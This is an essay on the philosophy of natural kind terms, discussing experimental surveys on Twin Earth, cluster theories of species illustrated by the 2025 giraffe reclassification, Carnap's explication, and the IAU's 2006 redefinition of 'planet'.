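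Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested whether people would express such a conflict openly if given the chance. They recruited 600 people online, of whom 391 answered two comprehension questions correctly. Each read one story, about a metal from an asteroid, a population of striped cats in Asia, or the liquid on Twin Earth. In one version, the thing looked and behaved exactly like gold, tigers or water but had a different inner nature. In the other, it also looked different. Participants could answer that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that it was in one sense but in another was "not truly water at all". The table gives percentages.

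| Story | Both, in different senses | Simply yes | Simply no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Tigers, same appearance | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Water, same appearance | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Gold, different appearance | 19 | 11 | 69 |
| Tigers, different appearance | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Water, different appearance | 15 | 4 | 81 |

Only a quarter of those who read about the watery liquid gave Putnam's answer. Another 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the appearance was the same, their average rating was 4.7 for the claim that the thing belonged to the kind in a sense and 4.4 for the claim that in a sense it did not, both only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

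The mixed answer is probably less popular than it looks. The stories end with scientists reporting that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", which comes close to telling readers that the word also has an everyday sense. And 15 to 25 per cent chose the mixed answer even when the thing had neither the look nor the structure of the kind, so some people may pick it because it sounds careful.

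In three experiments for *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä also found that people consider both appearance and underlying nature. The more a new sample resembled the standard samples, the more fully participants counted it as a member of the kind. But when Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues gave similar stories to 600 people for *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), using three different sets of questions, the answers did not fit the idea that "water" has two senses. They were consistent with underlying nature being the only criterion.

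The wording of the question may explain part of this conflict. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023), in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, report three studies with 1,723 people in total. In one of them, changing the question but not the story changed whether people went by inner nature.

Their first study covered ten countries and used two stories. In one, a liquid is just like water but has a different chemical structure. In the other, an explosion turns lemons into something like oranges. Compared with Americans, people in India and Indonesia were more likely to go by inner nature in the lemon story but less likely to do so in the water story. So cultures don't divide simply into those that go by structure and those that go by appearance.

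### Two senses, a balance, or a shift with context

Researchers have explained the mixed results in three ways. "Water" may have two senses, one based on appearance and one on structure. It may have a single sense that weighs both. Or what counts as water may depend on context, an explanation compatible with either of the others.

Average ratings can't tell two senses from a balance. Let a be 1 if a sample has the appearance of water and 0 if not, and let s be 1 or 0 in the same way for its structure. If speakers balance the two, and structure has weight w, their agreement that the sample is water is

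ws + (1 − w)a.

XYZ has a = 1 and s = 0, so everyone gives it 1 − w. Now suppose instead that there are two senses, and a proportion p of the answers go by structure alone while the rest go by appearance alone. The average for XYZ is then

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p,

which is the same number if p = w. The individual answers would differ, though. A balance predicts that they cluster around 1 − w, whereas two senses predict that they pile up at 0 and 1. In an unpublished study from 2018, from which Tobia and colleagues took their stories, Corcoran found middling averages made up largely of answers towards the two ends of the scale.

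This counts against the view that all speakers weigh appearance and structure in the same way. But it would also happen if each speaker had only one sense of the term and different speakers had different senses. To show that a single speaker has both senses, researchers have to find the same person using both.

Tobia and colleagues' mixed answer was meant to test whether "water" has two senses. But when Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja offered people the reply "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" in 2009, only 17 per cent chose it. One would expect people to welcome that reply if they knew that "water" had two senses. James Genone and Tania Lombrozo concluded in 2012 that most people use both descriptive and causal information in a single judgment about what a word refers to. This favours the view that the word has one sense, which balances the two kinds of information.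 The graded judgments in *Reports from Twin Earth* also favour this view.

In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue that natural kind terms have two senses and that the conversation determines which one applies. Devitt and Porter object that an ambiguous word normally has two regular uses. People sometimes use "bank" for rivers and sometimes for money. But when someone says that there is water in the Hoover Dam, the sentence is true in either sense, and nothing about the speaker shows which one she intended. Nichols and colleagues accept this and think it harmless. It would be if it happened occasionally, but it happens nearly every time anyone uses "water", so it is hard to see how speakers could have learned two senses. Chemists more plausibly have both, since they may use the word strictly in the laboratory and loosely at home.

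Context affects what people say. In another experiment, with 456 people, Tobia and colleagues told some that a university had to supply its students with water for a practical test, and others that a town did not allow residents to make pools of water without approval. Those told about the town were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid "water". A story about genetically modified salmon produced a similar difference between a market and a laboratory among 193 people recruited from graduate programmes at elite universities, so carelessness or lack of education is unlikely to explain the effect. Tobia and colleagues suggest that philosophers agreed with Putnam partly because philosophical discussion itself draws attention to structure.

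But context accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the first experiment and about 6 per cent among the graduate students. Someone who thinks that the town's rule covers the new liquid may also be thinking about the purpose of the rule more than the meaning of "water", since people can drown just as easily in a pool of XYZ.

People's use of a word can also shift with context without the word having two senses. Orange juice is high in both vitamins and sugar, and whether people call it healthy may depend on which they care about at the time, although "healthy" has one meaning. In the formula above, w would vary with the context. This account seems to fit the evidence so far best, provided that w also varies between people, but it is so flexible that few results could count against it.

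### Whether the answers are evidence about reference

Michael Devitt has long argued that asking people what a word refers to is the wrong method. Someone can use "water" well without having a reliable view about how words connect to things, so her answer may reflect her theory of language rather than how she uses the word. He thinks it is better to ask whether a sentence is true, because agreeing with a sentence is a way of using it. But the experimenter has still chosen the words, so the best test is to get people to write their own sentences.

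Devitt and Porter hoped to vindicate Kripke and Putnam by studying how people use a kind term in their own writing. They adapted a story from Nichols and colleagues about the catoblepas, which medieval writers described as a bull-like animal with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. In the story, historians discover that the writers had seen wildebeests and described them badly, so two supposed kinds of animal turn out to be one. Eighty people read the story and wrote what textbooks should say about catoblepas. Thirty treated catoblepas as real animals, 23 said or implied that there had never been any, and Devitt and Porter could not classify the other 27 answers.

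They then gave people sentences to judge. Of 38 people, 34 agreed that catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages. Of 40 others, 33 agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. When 62 people judged both sentences, one after the other, half contradicted themselves, nearly always by agreeing with both. Uncertainty doesn't easily explain this pattern, because in the other versions of the test, most people who rated their confidence rated it high.

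The story may be hard to judge because, as Kripke saw, people's answer to whether a supposed kind exists can depend on whether they already knew about the kind it turns out to be. The readers already knew about wildebeests, but the medieval writers in the story apparently did not.

Devitt and Porter conclude that different kind terms probably work in different ways, and that their own test and many earlier ones were faulty because the stories are fantastic or the words are new to the participants. People who have only just met the word "catoblepas" may not be competent to use it. Incompetence is a less convincing explanation for "water", which everyone can use. Contradictory answers about XYZ might instead reflect open texture, if past use never settled whether "water" applied to such a liquid. A questionnaire cannot easily separate the two explanations, but a confused person would probably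 settle on an answer once someone explained the case, whereas a person could remain torn if the word's application was unsettled.

In *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, Martí reports that when she asks her students whether pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs", about 80 per cent say yes. After some discussion, they see that renaming birds would not give pigs wings. Nobody would revise the theory of meaning because of their first answers, and Martí doubts that quick reactions to Twin Earth deserve more weight.

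Like Raatikainen, she thinks externalists need not claim that everyone classifies by hidden structure. People who call XYZ water may have a different standard for being the same liquid. In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, Cohnitz and Haukioja likewise think it is far from clear what sort of variation between speakers would count against externalism. Better evidence would come from having people name a sample before they know its composition, then seeing whether they call that name a mistake once they learn what the sample is made of. In Tobia and colleagues' stories, the chemists have already finished their analysis by the time participants judge.

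Hansen's *Experimental Philosophy of Language* distinguishes negative projects, which challenge philosophers' reliance on their own intuitions, from positive ones, which try to explain what words mean. The surveys have done better at the negative task. Some philosophers had written that nearly everyone shares Putnam's intuition, and a competent survey is enough to show that this is false. Showing that "water" covers XYZ would also require a reason to think that the majority's answers determine what the word covers.

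### Leslie's argument from childhood

The developmental studies raise a doubt about the intuition even where people share it. In *Essence and Natural Kinds: When Science Meets Preschooler Intuition* (2013), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued that Kripke's and Putnam's examples persuade people because they appeal to a way of thinking that everyone has had since early childhood. In outline:

1. People judge that a hidden nature makes a thing what it is because they are psychological essentialists.
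2. They become essentialists before they learn any science, so the judgment does not come from scientific knowledge.
3. Biologists and chemists have not found natures of the kind that essentialists expect.
4. These judgments are therefore poor evidence about what makes a thing the thing it is.

The third step has good support. *Childhood essentialism* notes that the members of a species do not all share a single inner property. Chemists had to choose whether isotopes mattered. People also think of race and gender in essentialist terms, which suggests that essentialist thinking is not a reliable guide to which categories have real natures.

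Machery and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first two steps. If essentialism about kinds is a basic feature of everyone's thinking, it should not vary so much between countries. People with more education were also more likely to go by chemical structure in the water story, so chemistry lessons seem to contribute to the judgment, at least about water. Leslie could reply that people already have the habit of essentialist thinking from childhood and only learn from the lessons which property to treat as the essence.

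Even if all four steps are right, they threaten Kripke's claim that water is H2O in every possible world much more than his account of naming. A bias can make people wrong about what the world contains and still affect what they mean. If speakers use "jade" intending to name whatever single nature the stones share, that intention helps determine what the word applies to, however they came to have it. But the stones turned out to have two natures, and an intention formed when speakers expected one doesn't determine which of the two the word should keep naming.

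## Species: kinds held together by clusters of properties

Leslie's third step, that biologists have not found the hidden natures people expect, is easiest to defend for species. Every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does, but biologists know of no gene or trait that belongs to all tigers, past and future, and to nothing else. Tigers share most of their genes with lions and leopards. Even if only tigers had a certain gene, a cub of two tigers could be born with a mutated copy and still be a tiger. Species also change. A gold atom from a billion years ago is just like one from today, but today's tigers have distant ancestors that were not tigers, even though no generation was a different species from its parents.

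Slater (2015) points out in *Natural Kindness* that a gene found in all and only the members of a species might not be what makes them members. Suppose a disease killed every tiger except a few that happened to share a rare gene. All and only the living tigers would then have the gene, but a cub born without it would not belong to a new species.

Some biologists and philosophers, following Michael Ghiselin and David Hull, conclude that a species is a single long-lasting thing with individual animals as its parts, rather than a kind. Slater reports that this view has broad support, but he sees no plausible way to extend it to cells, proteins or ecosystems, which biologists also sort into types.

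### Boyd's clusters

In papers from the late 1980s onwards, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that species can be natural kinds without having essences. He called them homeostatic property clusters, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. His account has four parts:

1. Certain properties occur together much more often than chance would explain. An animal with a tiger's stripes nearly always has a tiger's teeth and roar as well.
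2. Mechanisms keep the properties together. Tigers breed with other tigers, inherit their genes from shared ancestors, and face similar conditions, in which a cub that hunts badly starves.
3. No single property is required. A white tiger lacks the usual colour but has nearly everything else.
4. The definition of the kind consists of the cluster and the mechanisms, and biologists have to discover both.

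The first part explains why kinds are useful for prediction. If φᵢ and φⱼ are two properties in the cluster, then

P(x has φⱼ | x has φᵢ) > P(x has φⱼ),

usually by a wide margin. The second part gives a reason to expect this to hold for the next tiger too.

Boyd's clusters resemble those in the theory Kripke attacked, on which a weighted vote of properties decides what a term applies to. Boyd, however, groups properties that causes make occur together, rather than properties that speakers associate with the term. Kripke's imagined reptiles look like tigers, but not because they interbreed with tigers or descend from them, so Boyd can agree with Kripke that they are not tigers.

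The mechanisms therefore largely determine which organisms belong to a species. An odd-looking cub belongs if it comes from the same breeding population, while a whale's fins and streamlined shape do not make it a fish. Mechanisms can even outweigh resemblance within a species. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, discusses deep-sea anglerfish. In some species of these fish, a tiny male attaches himself to a far larger female. She breeds with him even though she looks more like the females of related species than like him.

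The boundary of a species is vague where the mechanisms that hold its cluster of properties together work only partly. For example, two populations that used to interbreed freely but now rarely do may be neither clearly one species nor clearly two.

### Four species of giraffe

Giraffes are a recent example. Scientists treated them as one species for more than 260 years, according to The New York Times (2025). *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances* explains that the usual classification into nine subspecies relied mainly on coat patterns and on where the animals lived. In an earlier assessment, the giraffe specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) called it "premature" to change the classification. The group changed its position in August 2025. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa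 spp.)* states that it "now recognizes four distinct giraffe species": the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes.

A task force had reviewed genetic, anatomical and geographical evidence. Geneticists had samples from more than 2,000 giraffes, according to AP's *How many giraffe species are in Africa?*, and found large differences between the lineages in nuclear DNA and in mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers. A study of 515 skulls found differences in shape, including in the ossicones, the bony knobs on a giraffe's head. The four lineages last shared a common ancestor about 280,000 years ago, according to The New York Times. The task force also considered rivers, rift valleys and dry regions that could have kept the populations apart, according to an announcement carried by Club of Mozambique.

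This fits Boyd's account well, since the skulls are evidence of separate clusters and the DNA is evidence of separate breeding. *Effective conservation and management of giraffe* describes the four lineages as reproductively isolated, but the geneticist Rasmus Heller cautioned in The New York Times that they have exchanged genes. Both can be accurate if the exchange was rare. Boyd's account doesn't specify how rare it must be for the lineages to count as four species. Some taxonomists still dispute the number of species, according to IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation*.

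People still call all four species giraffes after the split, but the scientific name *Giraffa camelopardalis*, which used to cover every giraffe, now covers only the northern one. Zoologists' rules tie a species name to a particular specimen or population, much as Kripke tied "gold" to a sample, but the rules don't determine how many other animals belong to the same species.

### How the split changes the count

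The division into species also affects how threatened giraffes appear to be. The estimates in the table come from *State of Giraffe 2025*, a Giraffe Conservation Foundation report by Marneweck, Brown and colleagues (2025). The last row gives the total for the four species.

| | 1995 | 2025 | Change | Red List category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 23,771 | 7,037 | −70% | Endangered (recommended) |
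| Reticulated | 36,000 | 20,901 | −42% | Endangered (recommended) |
| Masai | 72,290 | 43,926 | −39% | Vulnerable (recommended) |
| Southern | 31,700 | 68,837 | +117% | Least Concern (recommended) |
| All giraffes | 163,761 | 140,701 | −14% | Vulnerable (listed in 2016) |

The foundation classes the Masai giraffe as "Vulnerable" because its numbers fell by more than 30 per cent over three generations. If three generations are about 30 years, giraffes as a single species would no longer qualify by that measure, because the growing southern population offsets much of the decline elsewhere. When the four species are counted separately, three qualify as threatened.

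The estimates are rough. Part of the southern increase comes from better surveys and from counting animals on private land. For the reticulated giraffe, Marneweck and colleagues cite a fall of more than 50 per cent over three generations, although their own estimates show a fall of 42 per cent over 30 years.

The split doesn't always make giraffes look more threatened, either. The Red List had already assessed eight of the nine subspecies separately. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *Report on the Implementation of the Concerted Action for the Giraffe* (2025) gives the earlier categories as Endangered for the Masai giraffe and Critically Endangered for the Nubian and Kordofan giraffes, which are northern subspecies. The foundation now recommends moving each of them down one threat category. It recommends this for the Kordofan giraffe because earlier assessors had counted the same animals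 in South Sudan as both Kordofan and Nubian giraffes.

The reclassification also merged Rothschild's giraffe, then listed as Near Threatened, into the Nubian subspecies, which the foundation recommends listing as Endangered. Rothschild's giraffes in Uganda could therefore move up two threat categories even though their population has been growing.

These categories are recommendations. When the foundation reported in October 2025, the specialist group planned to assess each species for the Red List in 2026. The main treaties on migratory species and wildlife trade had listed giraffes as a single species.

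### One mechanism or two?

Boyd's account seems at first to give a clear answer about Twin Earth and jade. H2O and XYZ have the same cluster of familiar properties, but different molecules produce it. Nephrite and fei cui share the properties that carvers value but consist of different minerals. If the definition of a kind includes the mechanism that produces its properties, each pair is two kinds.

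Whether jade counts as one kind or two depends on how finely we describe the mechanism that holds its properties together. Interlocking crystals make both jadeite and nephrite tough, so on a coarser description they share one mechanism. XYZ might likewise stay liquid at room temperature because its molecules attract one another strongly, as water's do.

| Description of the mechanism | H2O and XYZ | Nephrite and fei cui | Giraffes |
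|---|---|---|---|
| coarse | one kind: molecules that attract strongly | one kind: interlocking crystals | one kind: descent from the first giraffes |
| finer | two kinds: different molecules | two kinds: amphibole and pyroxene | four kinds: largely separate breeding |
| finer still | more, if isotopes count | more, if each pyroxene counts | eight, if subspecies count |

The philosopher Carl Craver made this objection in 2009. *Two approaches to natural kinds* (Crane 2021) quotes his conclusion that "one can be led to lump or split the same putative kind" by consulting different mechanisms. Craver gave two reasons. First, a cluster is usually involved in several mechanisms, some of which produced it long ago while others maintain it now. For example, jade's texture explains why a carving doesn't break, while heat, pressure and fluids underground explain how the texture formed. Second, even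 after someone has picked a mechanism, where they draw its boundaries and how abstractly they describe it depend on what they want to predict or control.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi's example of Newtonian fluids, which also appears in Crane, supports the coarse descriptions. These fluids have a constant viscosity, which comes from chemical bonds in liquids but from density and temperature in gases. They share no microscopic mechanism, yet the same generalisations apply to them all.

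Boyd can accept much of this. Crane notes that Boyd didn't think every cluster needs an underlying mechanism, and that he came to tie kinds to the questions of a particular discipline. A carver who asks why a stone resists breaking needs to know about its texture, and a mineralogist who asks how its atoms fit together needs to know about its chains of silicon and oxygen. Once the question is clear, the stone's properties determine the answer, so the choice of kinds is not arbitrary.

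But people who used the word "jade" before 1863 need not have had either question in mind. In his early papers, Boyd combined his account with the causal theory of reference. He therefore faces the qua problem again, because several mechanisms at different levels of detail can fit the same samples. Crane argues that no single account of kinds can both explain successful prediction in all the sciences and supply the things that words like "water" directly refer to. Boyd later gave speakers' concepts and intentions a role in reference. A mineralogist can use his theory to work out which groupings of stones support predictions, but the theory leaves open which of those groupings "jade" already named.

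### Clusters without mechanisms

Slater proposes to drop the mechanisms. He finds it odd to call the structure of H2O a mechanism, because water has its familiar properties in virtue of that structure and nothing has to act on the properties to keep them together. Up quarks, which are found in protons, are a clearer case. They all have the same spin, charge and baryon number, and perhaps it is simply a law of nature that these properties go together.

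For Slater, a kind is a set of properties that cluster together stably enough for the predictions and explanations a particular science needs, which he calls a stable property cluster. Jade is one kind for carvers, because the predictions they need hold for both jadeite and nephrite, but a mineralogist who knows only that a stone is jade can't tell which elements it contains or exactly how dense it is.

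H2O and XYZ could also be one kind for a sailor and two for a chemist. If they behaved differently under high pressure, their shared cluster would be unstable under those conditions, which would matter to a chemist studying those conditions. Slater's account therefore still requires choosing which properties and conditions to consider. That choice is easier to make before anyone knows how a substance works, because observation alone can show whether properties stay together.

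For giraffes, though, the mechanism matters in practice. Conservationists sometimes move giraffes to places where they have become scarce or died out. If separate breeding maintains the differences among the four species, bringing southern giraffes into a northern population could erode those differences, even if the clusters had been stable until then. Slater can count this as a fact about the conditions under which the clusters are stable, but a conservationist would learn it by studying breeding.

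### Devitt's genetic essences

In a 2008 paper that Slater quotes, Devitt concludes instead from the way properties cluster that species have intrinsic essences, meaning underlying properties of the animals themselves. It is no accident that Indian rhinos have one horn (two, in Slater's paper), and the next Indian rhino will have one too. Devitt argues that something in the nature of the group, together with its environment, must explain this. He thinks it is probably largely genetic, because he can't see what else it could be.

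Slater answers that there may be no single explanation for why a cluster holds together. Genes help explain why a particular rhino grows one horn, but interbreeding and natural selection help explain why the population keeps the genes for it. Devitt can reply that those processes affect the next calf's horn only through the genes it inherits. That is a good answer about how the calf develops, but it doesn't show that the genes make the calf an Indian rhino, since a calf born hornless because of a mutation would still be an Indian rhino.

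Devitt seems to allow that a homeostatic cluster might count as an essence. If the essence is a cluster of genes, and a rhino can lack any one of them, his view can accommodate the mutant calf and is much closer to Boyd's. But it then shares Boyd's difficulty with boundaries. Any two giraffes are genetically more similar to each other than either is to an okapi, their closest living relative. Members of each of the four giraffe species are more similar still, and so are members of each subspecies. Genetic similarity exists at all these levels, so Devitt would need a further reason to place the essence at one of them.

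## Redefining on purpose: Carnap's fish and the demotion of Pluto

Zoologists who divide giraffes into species have to choose how finely to divide them, and they can choose with a purpose in mind. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a general procedure for such choices in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication. Someone who explicates a concept replaces an inexact everyday concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. Carnap set four requirements for the new concept:

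1. Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases in which they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowable.
2. Exactness: it has explicit rules of use that connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: scientists can use it to state many general laws.
4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the first three requirements permit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept relevant to the old context, while the other three requirements make the replacement worthwhile. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false, because the old concept is too inexact to be a standard of correctness.

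One of his examples was "fish". In its old everyday sense, he wrote, the word meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so it covered whales. Zoologists replaced this with a concept he called *piscis*, which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Animals that meet these stricter conditions share many other features, while animals that merely live in water have little else in common. The new concept therefore let zoologists make many more generalisations, though they no longer had a single word for everything someone might catch at sea. The change did more than sharpen a vague boundary, because whales had been clear cases of fish in the old sense.

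Biologists who classify strictly by descent have since lost interest in *piscis*. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so a group that includes lungfish and salmon but excludes cows is not a complete branch of the tree of life. How fruitful a concept is depends on the theory scientists use it with.

### Whether whales had ever been fish

Followers of Kripke and Putnam usually say that zoologists discovered that whales had never been fish, because they had never been the same kind of animal as cod and herring. Carnap thought the old sentence "whales are fish" was true and that zoologists then changed the concept. LaPorte holds that the old word was vague, so zoologists could correctly have decided that whales were fish, that they were not, or that "fish" named no natural kind, though they could not correctly have decided that whales were rodents.

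D. Graham Burnett's *Trying Leviathan* (2007) describes an 1818 court case that gives some evidence. New York required dealers to have fish oil inspected, and Samuel Judd refused to pay for the inspection of whale oil, arguing that whales were not fish. A leading naturalist testified for him, but the jury found against him. Legislators then exempted whale oil from the law.

The jurors had heard the anatomical evidence and did not treat the ordinary use of "fish" as a mistake, which is a problem for the view that zoologists had discovered it was one. But they were interpreting a law about oil, so they may have been thinking about the law's purpose. The parties could also argue the point in court, which suggests that usage was less settled than Carnap's account implies. LaPorte's view fits the case best, although one verdict in New York is weak evidence about English speakers in general.

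### Twelve planets, then eight

Astronomers redefined "planet" within a fortnight, and much of the argument is on record. It arose from discoveries beyond Neptune. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto there in 1930, and for decades it seemed to be alone. From 1992, astronomers found many more icy bodies in the region, which is called the Kuiper Belt. In 2005 they announced Eris, which Magnus describes as 27 per cent more massive than Pluto, so it was hard to call Pluto a planet and deny that Eris was one.

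The International Astronomical Union (IAU) also had a bureaucratic reason to hurry. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Moons Are Planets* that it had a procedure for naming small bodies and thought it could not name Eris until it knew whether Eris was a planet. They think the IAU should have changed the procedure instead of hurrying.

Magnus points out that Kripke's picture of naming doesn't help here. The planets have no composition in common, since Mars is rock and Jupiter is mostly gas, so pointing at Mars would not settle whether "planet" covered Pluto.

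In a draft of 16 August 2006, the IAU (2006) proposed that a planet is any body that orbits a star, is neither a star nor a moon, and is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round. This would have given the Solar System 12 planets, adding Ceres, Eris and Pluto's companion Charon to the existing nine. Charon qualified because, according to SpaceNews, the pair's centre of gravity lies outside Pluto, which made them a double planet. A dozen more candidates were on a watchlist.

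Many astronomers who study orbits objected, and over about four days they wrote an alternative. On 24 August, members in Prague adopted it. Under this definition, a planet (a) orbits the Sun, (b) is massive enough to be nearly round, and (c) has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight bodies qualify, and a footnote lists them. Pluto, Ceres and Eris became "dwarf planets", which are not planets under it.

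A rival resolution would have called the eight planets "classical planets", so dwarf planets could have counted as planets of another sort (IAU 2006). It received 91 votes, and many more members voted against it (IAU 2006). Nobody counted the votes on the main rule, which the IAU reported as passing with "a great majority". Owen Gingerich, who had chaired the committee behind the draft, remembered a margin of about six votes in 400. He may have been thinking of the vote on calling bodies like Pluto "plutonian objects", which failed by 183 to 186.

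### Mercury in Pluto's orbit

The adopted rule is a weak explication by Carnap's second requirement, because it gives no numerical threshold for roundness or for clearing an orbit. Asteroids share Jupiter's orbit, for example, so a strict reader could deny that Jupiter has cleared it. Magnus answers that Jupiter's gravity, together with the Sun's, holds many of those asteroids in two clusters, one ahead of the planet and one behind it, so they are evidence that Jupiter dominates its orbit.

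Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, make this idea exact. They ask whether a body could clear its zone within a set time, such as 10 billion years, rather than whether it has done so. For a body that orbits the Sun, let m be its mass in Earth masses and a its average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. Its score is

Π = 807 m / a^(9/8),

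and it can clear its zone if Π is greater than 1. Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, about 54, and Ceres has the highest score of the rest, about 0.04. No body in the Solar System comes near the threshold, so the exact choice of time makes no difference to which bodies qualify.

The score depends on a body's location as well as its own properties. The table applies the formula to Mercury and Pluto, each in its own orbit and in the other's.

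| | In Mercury's orbit | In Pluto's orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 130 | 0.7 |
| Pluto | 5 | 0.03 |

If Pluto and Mercury exchanged places, Pluto would be a planet and Mercury would not, although neither would have changed inside. So on this definition, being a planet is very unlike being gold. Margot and colleagues reply that astronomers already classify comets and asteroids by their orbits.

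### Twenty years of dispute

Metzger and colleagues argue that what a body orbits should not affect whether it counts as a planet. Galileo called Jupiter's moons planets, and he used the mountains on the Moon to argue that the Earth and the other planets were the same sort of thing. Metzger and colleagues say that astronomers went on classing moons as planets until the 1920s, then gradually adopted a popular usage. They propose classifying bodies by their geology again, which would make large round moons planets. Magnus and others cite Ceres as a precedent, saying that it lost its status as a planet in the nineteenth century once astronomers had found other asteroids. Metzger and colleagues dispute this, saying that astronomers still counted asteroids as planets in 1930.

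Margot and colleagues use a clustering program to defend classifying moons separately from planets. When they gave it the orbital distances of the 35 most massive bodies in the solar system, excluding the Sun, it put the moons in one cluster and everything that orbits the Sun in the other. When they gave it the masses of the 18 that orbit the Sun, it separated the eight planets from the rest, though three clusters fitted about as well as two. They consider the method impartial, but its results depend on the measurements they chose. Moons orbit much closer to their planets than planets do to the Sun, so a program given only distances was likely to separate them. It might have grouped the bodies differently if they had given it geological data.

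A third approach classifies bodies by how they formed. Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, defined a planet as an end product of the process by which material in a disk around a star collects into larger bodies. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, likewise argues that history helps mark out natural categories, including species and minerals.

Each approach gives a different list or a different reason for the same list:

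| What makes something a planet | Planets in the Solar System | Is Pluto one? |
|---|---|---|
| round, and orbits a star (2006 draft) | 12, with more to come | yes |
| round, and has cleared its orbit (2006 rule) | 8 | no |
| can clear its orbit in 10 billion years | 8 | no |
| orbits a star and has a mass between 10²³ kg and 13 Jupiters | 8 | no |
| round, whatever it orbits | over 100 | yes |

The fourth row is a simpler proposal by Margot and colleagues, which avoids the dependence on distance. The figure in the last row comes from Pearson (2026), *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*. No row gives nine planets. Magnus concludes that there could be eight planets or more than a dozen, but that no grouping useful to astronomers includes Pluto but leaves out Eris and Ceres.

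Carnap's requirements do not settle which definition of "planet" is best. The 2006 rule is closest to the old list, while the versions with numbers are more exact. Someone who studies orbits can explain more by grouping bodies that dominate their neighbourhoods, and a geologist by grouping round ones. Roundness is also hard to make exact. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) notes that there is no agreed standard for how round a body must be.

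Planets around other stars raise further difficulties because the 2006 rule mentions only the Sun. In 2018 the IAU adopted a working definition that requires these planets to orbit a star, a stellar remnant or a brown dwarf, which is a body too light to be a star but heavier than a planet. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a newly reported world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, which itself orbits a star. Astronomers were unsure whether to call it a planet or a moon. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass–Radius Plane* (2025) would also classify bodies that orbit nothing as planets, if they have between 0.02 Earth masses and 13 Jupiter masses. It bases the lower limit on Saturn's moon Mimas, but Mimas has only about a three-thousandth of the mass at that limit.

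Margot and Gladman tried to have the IAU vote on their definition in 2024. According to UCLA SETI's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution*, the division for planetary systems wanted a wider discussion first and declined to put the definition to a vote. The next opportunity is the 2027 general assembly. Metzger and colleagues object to voting at all, because they think scientists should settle a classification by using it. Only about 400 of the IAU's roughly 9,000 members voted in 2006.

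### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication cannot solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, puts the worry generally, saying that an answer about Gs does not answer a question about Fs. Pinder, in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, thinks that this familiar summary is unfair to Strawson and that his full argument survives the usual replies.

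The worry now extends to conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts for scientific, political and moral purposes. Belleri (2021) treats it, for simplicity, as changing a term's intension and extension. Suppose a child asked in 2005 how many planets there are, and an astronomer answered "eight" in 2007. If "planet" covered different things in the answer than in the question, it is unclear whether the astronomer answered what the child asked.

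One reply appeals to what a concept is for. Sally Haslanger, who proposed new definitions of gender and race, asks what purposes people have for a concept and which version would best serve them. Others have proposed that a revised concept keeps the same subject if it has the same function as the old one. If people needed "planet" to name the main bodies that orbit the Sun, the astronomer did answer the child. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, adds that these debates are confusing because the participants start from very different accounts of concepts.

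Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), doubts that most words have such a useful function. The only function that all uses of "salmon" share may be to talk about salmon. He answers Strawson's challenge by appealing instead to continuity of topic. Topics are coarser than extensions, so two people can say the same thing about planets even if their words cover slightly different bodies. This fits ordinary usage, since nobody thinks the astronomers of 2005 and 2007 were discussing unrelated matters. Sundell argues that the reply answers only one version of the challenge.

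### Concepts people value for their own sake

These replies were meant for people who want to understand something or reform how they think about it. Suppose instead that a woman in 1750 leaves money to protect fish. She calls whales fish and loves them as much as cod. Her trustees later learn zoology and must decide whether to keep protecting whales.

Carnap's account gives them no reason to stop. Zoologists can state more laws about *piscis*, but she did not leave the money to help anyone state laws. The similarity requirement doesn't protect her wishes either, because the new concept has to match the old one only in most cases, and the whales can be among the exceptions.

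Asking about function helps if she had a further purpose, such as keeping the sea full of life, because the trustees can then see that whales serve it too. But if she valued fish for their own sake, the function of her concept was only to pick out what she loved, and the trustees would have to find out which features of the animals she cared about. Cappelen's test is too easy to pass, because trustees who abandon the whales are still on the topic of fish even though they have stopped protecting some of the animals she wanted to protect.

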